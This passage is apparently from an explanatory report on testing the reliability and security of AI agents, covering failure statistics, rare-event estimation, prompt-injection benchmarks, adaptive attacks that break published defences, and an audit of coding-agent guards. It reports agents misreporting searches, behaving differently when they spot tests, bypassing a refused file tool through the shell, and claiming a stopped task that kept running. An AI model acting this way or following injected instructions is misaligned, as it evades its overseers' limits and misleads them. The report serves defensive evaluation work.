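Testing can support more modest claims. Engineers tested the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with about 46,000 demands. According to Littlewood, a failure-free test of that length gives 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

Combining several systems does not avoid the limit, because testing would also have to show that they fail independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Butler and Finelli show that confirming independence by experiment would take as much testing as confirming the combined failure rate directly. Three language models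 trained on much the same text would presumably share many mistakes too.

### Prior confidence and conservative Bayesian inference

The even odds apply when the test is the only evidence about the system. Aircraft software can meet its target because engineers also study its design and construction, and so have reasons to think it has few faults or none. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident before testing that the system has no faults. If it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure.

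The method is conservative because it makes the worst possible assumption about the remaining 5%. If the system has a frequent fault, the test would probably have exposed it. If the fault is extremely rare, it will probably not appear in the next 10*n* hours either. The most damaging fault lies somewhere in between. Let *x* be the probability that a system with such a fault passes the test. The probability of no failure in the next 10*n* hours is then

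(0.95 + 0.05*x*^11) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*),

which is never lower than about 96%. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning behind the even odds would give 1 in 11, or 9%.

Nearly all of that 96% comes from the prior. Before any testing, engineers who are 95% sure that the system has no faults are at least 95% sure that it won't fail. Testing helps more with shorter predictions, and for the next *n* hours the worst-case probability of no failures is about 99%. This suits a gradual rollout, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's record then supports the claim for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method by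 finding the worst prediction across a collection of starting assumptions, so that an assessor doesn't have to defend just one.

With the tenfold multiplier, the company could support a claim about a year's work with about 37 million failure-free tests, or five weeks of the agent's work. But it would need grounds for 95% confidence that the model has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning lacks such grounds, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are too opaque to justify the confidence. "Actions the operator would approve" also has no specification, so it isn't clear what having no faults would mean.

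For some models the assumption is known to be false. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Most of these failures were rare, but their probability was not zero. The best models of late 2026 probably do much better, though nobody has shown that their failure rate is exactly zero.

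The method is much better suited to the guard. An engineer who has verified a few hundred lines of code may reasonably be 95% confident that they contain no faults. Littlewood also shows how such a simple backup can strengthen a claim about a complex system. Suppose the model proposes a forbidden deletion once in 10,000 actions, and there is a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw. If the two are independent, the probability that any given action is a forbidden deletion is at most one in a million. But that figure averages two very different cases. There is a 99% chance that no forbidden deletion ever happens, and a 1% chance that there are up to 100 a day.

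### What a valid test requires

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that someone can recognise a wrong action, that the tests are independent, and that the system stays the same. These conditions are hard to meet even for conventional software, and a language model makes each one harder to meet.

The company has to draw its test tickets at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the agent receives in real use. OpenAI has tried something close to this with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real conversations with one model, had the model's successor write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts were mostly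 within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

This is a good result for a new method, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the live system. If the company's estimate were too low by the same factor, one wrong action a year would become one every two and a half weeks.

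Usage also changes over time. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the model's standing instructions may partly explain this. The maintenance agent's usage profile would change whenever the company bought new software or took on a new supplier.

A realistic test of deletion also requires a machine with plausible files, because the company can't risk its real ones on an untested agent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of tool calls, and a third model try to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model was also given a copy of the code and records of earlier calls, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

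Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and one that is careful only during tests could pass any number of them. When asked to classify its own sessions, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rates for the simulated conversations were close to those for real ones.

Somebody must then judge every action. If people spent a minute on each of 1.1 billion actions, the work would take about 10,000 person-years, so a program or another model has to do it. If the judge misses half the wrong actions at random, the lowest failure rate the company can rule out doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If it always misses a certain kind of mistake, such as deleting logs that an auditor will want, a longer test does not help. If it wrongly flags one good action in a million, people have 1,100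 cases to investigate. A simple program can judge the deletion claim by comparing the files before and after, but there is no such program for operator approval.

Tasks stop being independent as soon as the agent remembers anything from earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt classical reliability methods to language models, but only for tasks that each start in a fresh session. They explicitly exclude agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next. If the maintenance agent wrongly notes that a folder is disposable, it may repeat the mistake on the next hundred tickets. A thousand actions based on the same notes may provide little more evidence than one independent test.

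Failures also cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of an OpenAI model's failures occurred in versions where a particular fraction was 2/7. Random sampling can still estimate the failure rate accurately if the test profile matches real use. But if 2/7 became ten times as common there, the failure rate would rise about eightfold with no change to the model.

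Usually the model does change. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out within eight months. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the tests since then, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The same caution applies to a new model. The company could run its tests in parallel instead of waiting three years, but at one cent per test it would pay $11 million for each new version. Old results can help the company choose what to test, but they cannot simply count towards the 1.1 billion tests.

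Even a small change of wording can change a model's response. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An edit to the agent's standing instructions could plausibly have a similar effect. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may handle a ticket correctly once and get the same ticket wrong the next time.

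### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Much recent research aims to measure rare failures without billions of tests. One approach makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal values to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the real model) / (probability under the altered model).

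If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the real model gives it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting requires. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and concentrates sampling on the most suspicious answers. In Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a program generates many answers in parallel and pauses them at intervals. It copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts their weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. One experiment measured how often stories turned toxic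 when written by a very small children's-story model. About a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. One of the best versions of the method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could be badly wrong.

Some methods search over inputs instead. Kim and colleagues learn which versions of a maths problem cause failures, sample those more often, and then correct the estimated error rate for the uneven sampling. For error rates of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, this took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling.

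*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs from a model's replies alone. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one reply in ten is long, and one in ten of those is very long, then one in 100 is very long. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. However, they generated their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

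Testers can also extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

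If a 156-fold saving carried over to the maintenance agent, 1.1 billion tests would become about 7 million, which the company could afford. But the comparisons with direct counting described here only go down to probabilities of about one in 100,000, and the company needs estimates at a few in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which it describes as out of reach for direct sampling. Estimates in that range are also hard to check, because repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison at one in a billion would take more than ten billion direct samples.

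These methods can also miss failures. Liu and colleagues tested an older technique on requests about illegal goods, where direct sampling had found a harmful answer about once in 400 attempts. It estimated the probability as zero in all five runs. A company that saw only that estimate might conclude that the model was safe. These methods are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but an estimate of zero is not equivalent to a billion failure-free tests.

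### An attacker chooses the input

Suppose the company meets every condition and passes all 1.1 billion tests. It can then make a claim about the average failure rate,

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that ticket *x* arrives in ordinary use and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the agent goes wrong on it. An attacker ignores *q* and looks for the ticket with the highest *f*(*x*), which can be 1 even when the average is tiny.

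Suppose a certain ticket always makes the agent send out its configuration files, but would turn up by chance only once in a trillion tickets. It would add one in a trillion to *p*, and a test with 1.1 billion tickets would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The company could correctly claim less than one wrong action a year in ordinary use, but an attacker who found the ticket could cause 10,000 harmful actions by sending it once to every machine.

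Finding such a ticket may not take long, since a harmless rephrasing raised Phi-4's failure rate by a factor of about 200,000. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as test queries, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly treat security as separate from reliability, because any claim about security needs a description of the attacker. The company could add malicious tickets to its test, but it would learn the failure rate only for those tickets, and an attacker can write different ones.

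## What attack experiments show

The company can test how its maintenance agent handles malicious tickets by having people or programs write some and counting how many work. This gives a success rate for the attacks they tried, but inferring from it how well new attacks would work is much harder.

### How a prompt-injection experiment works

The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, and plants text in the material the agent will read. The planted text asks for an action the user would not want, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. After each run, a program checks whether the agent took that action. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it did. Testers also record how often the agent finished the ordinary task, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

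Later attack experiments followed the design of AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark on which CaMeL was tested. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attackers' tasks in more than 900 combinations. The attacker's instructions are planted where outsiders' text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Fixed code, rather than a language model, checks the result, for example whether money moved. The benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's task openly, as a request, to check that the agent can do it.

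AgentDojo's attacks come from templates written in advance. The 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* criticises such benchmarks because their attacks do not respond to what the agent's tools return. It also finds that four of the five benchmarks it examined mostly score attacks as either succeeding or failing, so an agent that gets halfway to leaking a file may count as safe.

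Newer test sets use more realistic tasks. AgentDyn, which *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes as an extension of AgentDojo, has 60 harder tasks and 560 attack cases. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the agent has to change its plans as it works, and some text from third parties contains helpful instructions. Support tickets can also contain helpful instructions, so an agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates test cases, classes only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user. It also cites a result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, in which no attack succeeded but CaMeL completed none of the tasks. *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection tests from existing benchmarks of agent capabilities.

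### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a system against a fixed set of attacks shows how it handles attacks that its developers could have seen beforehand. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries a text and revises it after observing the result.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to give forbidden help. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team used three kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants, choosing for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work.

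| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ: every case tested; Meta SecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

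Meta SecAlign trains a model to separate instructions from data. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it in the same setting with an adaptive attacker and got 96%.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction to make that call probably came from the data. Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little, but an attacker who knew nothing about the design still succeeded in 76% of cases.

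The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one largely as its designers had. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the underlying models dated from 2025 or earlier. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded on all of them.

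### What the laboratories report for 2026 models

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Several now use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people attack leading models. Gray Swan collects the attacks that worked on several models and tries them on others. The September 2026 version of the benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Attackers try to make the models take forbidden actions, including stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments.

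The table gives the estimated probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose tests used nearly identical sets of about 1,800 attacks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
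| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% |

Most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists were between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. These figures are from September. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2.

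Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In late 2025, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic has since retired its older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

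Anthropic's tests of browser agents give a cleaner comparison. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 in that model's system card. Progress has not been steady, though, as the rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

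A model can also resist attacks much better in one setting than in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

Even the September figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Between the July and September results, Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic changed the test set-up. At 15 attempts, Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 20.0% to 27.0%.

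A more serious limitation is that the attacks used to test Fable 5.1 were developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that competitors attacked directly, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 doesn't tell the company with the maintenance agent what happens when somebody tailors attacks to that agent.

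### A stronger attacker on the same test

Anthropic's September card also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its successes and failures and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column shows results with what Anthropic calls probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

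| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of only 0.56% on this test. Two months later, a better attacker succeeded nine times out of ten. The July figure might reasonably have led a buyer to think the model was close to immune.

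Anthropic considers the stronger test very permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it then attacks. Real attackers usually do not know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. However, an attacker can rent access to many of the same models and practise in private. They would still have to guess the target company's instructions and tools, though a former employee or supplier might know them.

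The Fable 5.1 result comes from how Anthropic's system routes requests. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking or dangerous biology, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hacking and biological misuse had made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, so the company needs to test the whole system it will run.

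The 2,826 failures are still encouraging evidence about the newer model. But they are not a random sample, because the classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

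On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.1% of attempts to attack Fable 5.1 succeed. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who sends one ticket to each of the company's 10,000 machines would expect about ten successes. To keep the chance of any success across those 10,000 attempts below 5%, the rate would have to be below about one in 195,000.

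Attack attempts are not independent. In the July tests, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so further attempts often fail for the same reason as earlier ones.

A low average success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can look for the easy scenarios. In the September tests of computer use, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, an average of 0.18%. All five were in the same scenario, one of 14, where the success rate was 2.5%. An attacker who found that scenario and made 200 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

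The company can limit the number of attempts by capping how many tickets an outsider may send and having the agent stop reading a sender's tickets after a few suspicious ones. These measures help against an attacker who learns by trial and error on the company's machines, but not against one who already has a ticket that works.

### Why a failed attack gives no upper limit

The success rate of the most effective attack tested is a lower limit on the success rate of the most effective possible attack. The experiment gives no upper limit, because testers try only some of the attacks that an attacker could write. If every tested attack fails, the lower limit is zero, which adds no information because a success rate can't be below zero.

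Failure-free testing does not give a reliable bound on the success rate of future attacks either. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test. If those attempts were independent random draws from the attacks the agent will face in use, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks succeed. But testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and there is no reason to expect future attackers to choose from the same set.

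Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In 1972, Anderson reached the same conclusion about tiger teams. Cryptographers also rely partly on failed attacks, but they state precisely how much computing power they assume an attacker has, and people may attack the same cipher for decades, while the model in the company's agent may be a few months old.

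Failed attacks still have some value if the company records who tried, what they knew and how long they had. If five specialists with full access to the design fail for a month, that gives some indication of how much effort an attack would take, and it rules out attacks that those specialists would have found easily. Repeating the same attacks on each new version also shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

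Successful attacks are more informative, because one is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Attack experiments are therefore a good complement to a proof about a guard. The proof that the agent never deletes a file outside "scratch" assumes that the guard intercepts every deletion. Testers can look for a scheduled job, link or installer that bypasses the guard, and deleting a single file elsewhere this way would show that the assumption is false. They can do this without having to fool the model, by replacing it with a program that issues any commands they choose, because the proof already assumes an attacker with that much control.

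### Can the problem be solved in the model?

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received. Training a model to treat instructions and data differently does not create that separation.

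David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the maintenance agent could not delete anything while handling an outsider's ticket. CaMeL and FIDES are attempts to keep such an agent useful without giving the agent's powers to the ticket's author.

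Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its own browser agent. In one attack it found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) also warns that injected text can lead agents in Windows to leak data or install malware.

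Later results give some grounds for optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Training has also improved. StruQ and Meta SecAlign used attacks prepared in advance for training, and Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition this kind of training fails against adaptive attackers. Searching for new attacks throughout training did produce real robustness there, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

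OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which cuts successful attacks by a factor of about 18. These tests also use GPT-Red, so they may partly measure how well Astra learned to resist one family of attackers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

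David C's argument leaves open the possibility that a model could resist almost every attack anyone can devise. Without a built-in boundary, nobody can guarantee the separation, but a model might still learn to make the distinction very reliably. So far, the evidence of reliability comes from tests against particular attackers, and the Opus 5 results show how quickly a better attacker can overturn it. To support the claim that the agent never deletes a file outside "scratch", the company should assume that some ticket will fool the model, and rely on the guard.

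A more resistant model is still worth having, because it may be the only protection when the guard can't judge a request, such as a ticket asking the agent to delete the audit logs in "scratch". OpenAI hopes that people will eventually be able to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague". But a scam that fools one careful employee will probably not fool the next, whereas an attack that fools one agent could fool all 10,000 copies that a company runs.

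## What audits and incidents show about deployed systems

The company with the maintenance agent has to assume that some ticket will fool its model, so it needs to know whether the agents it could install have guards in the right places. In their October 2026 study, Li and colleagues examined agents already in use and found equivalents for only 11 of 116 operating-system mechanisms. Microsoft has started building guards for agents into Windows, and several well-documented failures show what they need to cover.

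### What the audit looked for

Li and colleagues took their list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks rather than papers about agents, so that it would include protections nobody had thought of giving an agent. The mechanisms belong to 19 subsystems, such as processes, files, networking, identity and time. To reach a verdict on each mechanism, the team searched the research literature and the documentation and source code of five products. Three are coding agents that run in a terminal: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The other two, OpenHands and AutoGPT, are open platforms for running agents.

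| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | The agent has the function, but the safeguard relies on the model's obedience or covers only one route | A path check in the file tool that the shell lacks | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but works differently enough that the usual reasoning fails | An audit log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |
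| Novel | Has no parallel in operating systems | Tokens, a computing resource that also costs money | 9 |

All nine novel mechanisms also carry one of the other verdicts, so the first four rows add up to 116.

Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected, which seems right. An administrator who finds no limit on network traffic knows to add one. But after watching the file tool refuse a forbidden write, the administrator may reasonably think the agent cannot make that write at all.

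Seven of the 11 equivalents are ordinary functions. The other four are protections at the boundary between the agent and its host machine, such as sandboxing and hooks (points where other software can inspect a tool call and block it). Most of the missing mechanisms are protections inside that boundary. Agents lack all six mechanisms that limit resource use, five of the six for networking and nine of the 12 for files.

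Li and colleagues judged 84 mechanisms by reasoning from documentation and design. They tested 25 in experiments and relied on other people's measurements, attacks or documentation for ten, three of which they also tested. "Missing" means they found no counterpart, so a product could still have an undocumented one.

### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

The team ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers with no route to the internet, all connected to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model to test whether the harness blocks an action whatever the model does. In others, the real model chose what to do, and the team repeated each of these tests five times.

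The main finding is that access checks sit in individual tools and not in the process that runs them. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode, but the shell tool had no such limit. In all five runs with the real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. These runs contained no malicious text. The model was trying to finish its task and used another tool it had.

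By default, Codex CLI confines the agent with a sandbox in the kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. But in "bypass" mode, which people choose when they don't want to approve each step, all three agents could write outside the folder through the shell. The company would be tempted to choose this mode too, since nobody can approve a million actions a day.

Network access follows the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a web-fetching tool that checks the destination, but in all three products a shell command could reach an internal server without that check. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server in all five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's agent didn't reach it because the model never tried, not because a guard stopped it. Since all three products used the same model, Li and colleagues suspect that their different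 instructions and tools influenced its behavior.

The model's good behaviour also hid other missing checks. If a person edits a file while an agent is working on it, the agent may overwrite the new version with its own. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool checks for this. Yet the person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs with the real model, usually because the model read the file again first. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, 99 successes support a loss rate below about 3%, provided the company's files resemble those in the test. If the agent made 10,000 such edits a day, up to about 300 could still be lost.

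Agents also trust records that they write themselves. All three load their saved notes into the model's input at the start of the next session, so a note influenced by a malicious ticket could affect how the agent handles later ones. When a session resumes, all three load the saved transcript without checking who wrote each entry, and each accepted a forged user message in all eight runs. They did not restore the earlier session's permission mode, which is a sensible precaution. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts. If the maintenance agent deletes the wrong files in that mode, its transcript may be unreliable evidence for an investigator because the agent could have altered it.

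The coding agents differed in how well they could stop running tasks. Codex CLI stopped a task precisely. Claude Code reported that it had stopped one, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks. An agent can start sub-agents to do part of its work. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. This keeps a sub-agent from gaining write access there that its parent lacks, but a sub-agent that only needs to read one ticket still gets its parent's write access.

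Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested these monitors with five kinds of faulty reply, including empty replies and dropped connections, and both products blocked the action every time. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. But the team did not try to trick a monitor into approving a harmful action. Each monitor reads text that the agent controls, so a malicious ticket could influence the monitor through the agent.

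### How far the results reach

Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the team expected from the documentation. For seven, the experiments gave a more precise description. Only two verdicts changed, both from "missing" to "degraded", because the products do have task identifiers and labels showing which agent sent a message, but neither is reliable.

Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate. Two changes in 25 is 8%, or about seven of the 84. If all seven were mechanisms now counted as missing, the total missing would fall from 65 to 58, exactly half. This is only a rough guide because the team did not test a random sample. They gave priority to mechanisms that documentation could not settle, so the untested verdicts may be more reliable, but nobody has checked.

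Five runs per test is also a small sample. When something happens in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency starts at 57%, so it could still fail to happen about two times in five. The scripted runs don't have this problem, because the harness treats the same tool call the same way each time. The finding about where the checks are located is supported by these runs, which are the stronger evidence.

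The experiments covered one model and particular versions of three products, all running without their interactive interface, so an update could change any of the results. Li and colleagues notified the vendors but don't regard any of the behaviours they reported as an exploit, since each requires write access to the user's files. They also didn't measure attack success rates. The company can learn from the study which boundaries to build for itself, but not how often an attacker would succeed in practice or which product is safest.

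### Which defences meet Anderson's requirements

Li and colleagues also graded published defences against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Always runs | Agent cannot alter it | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model's instructions | No | No | No |
| Marking outsiders' text as data (Spotlighting) | No | No | No |
| Training the model to separate instructions from data (StruQ, SecAlign) | Partly | No | No |
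| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal rules that code enforces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No defence that works through the model's input or training gets a single "yes". The study bases this on where each defence is located. Nasr and colleagues reached the same conclusion by attacking defences, and their adaptive attackers beat Spotlighting, StruQ and a version of SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

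The good grades need more caution, because they describe what a type of defence can achieve when built well. A hook always runs on the tool calls it covers, but in the experiments, checks in deployed products often covered one tool but not another. The last column also applies an easier test than Anderson's. Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to prove correct. A sandbox with a one-page policy passes the easier test, but if Linux enforces that policy, the sandbox still depends on a kernel that nobody has proved correct.

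A sandbox can keep the agent away from the payroll files, but the agent will still load a forged transcript and treat every ticket as a possible source of instructions. Li and colleagues give the highest priority to two missing protections. One is a way to undo a task that fails halfway, and the other is a record of every tool call, stored where the agent cannot write to it. The company needs the first to reverse a bad deletion and the second to find out which ticket caused it.

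### What Microsoft shipped on Windows

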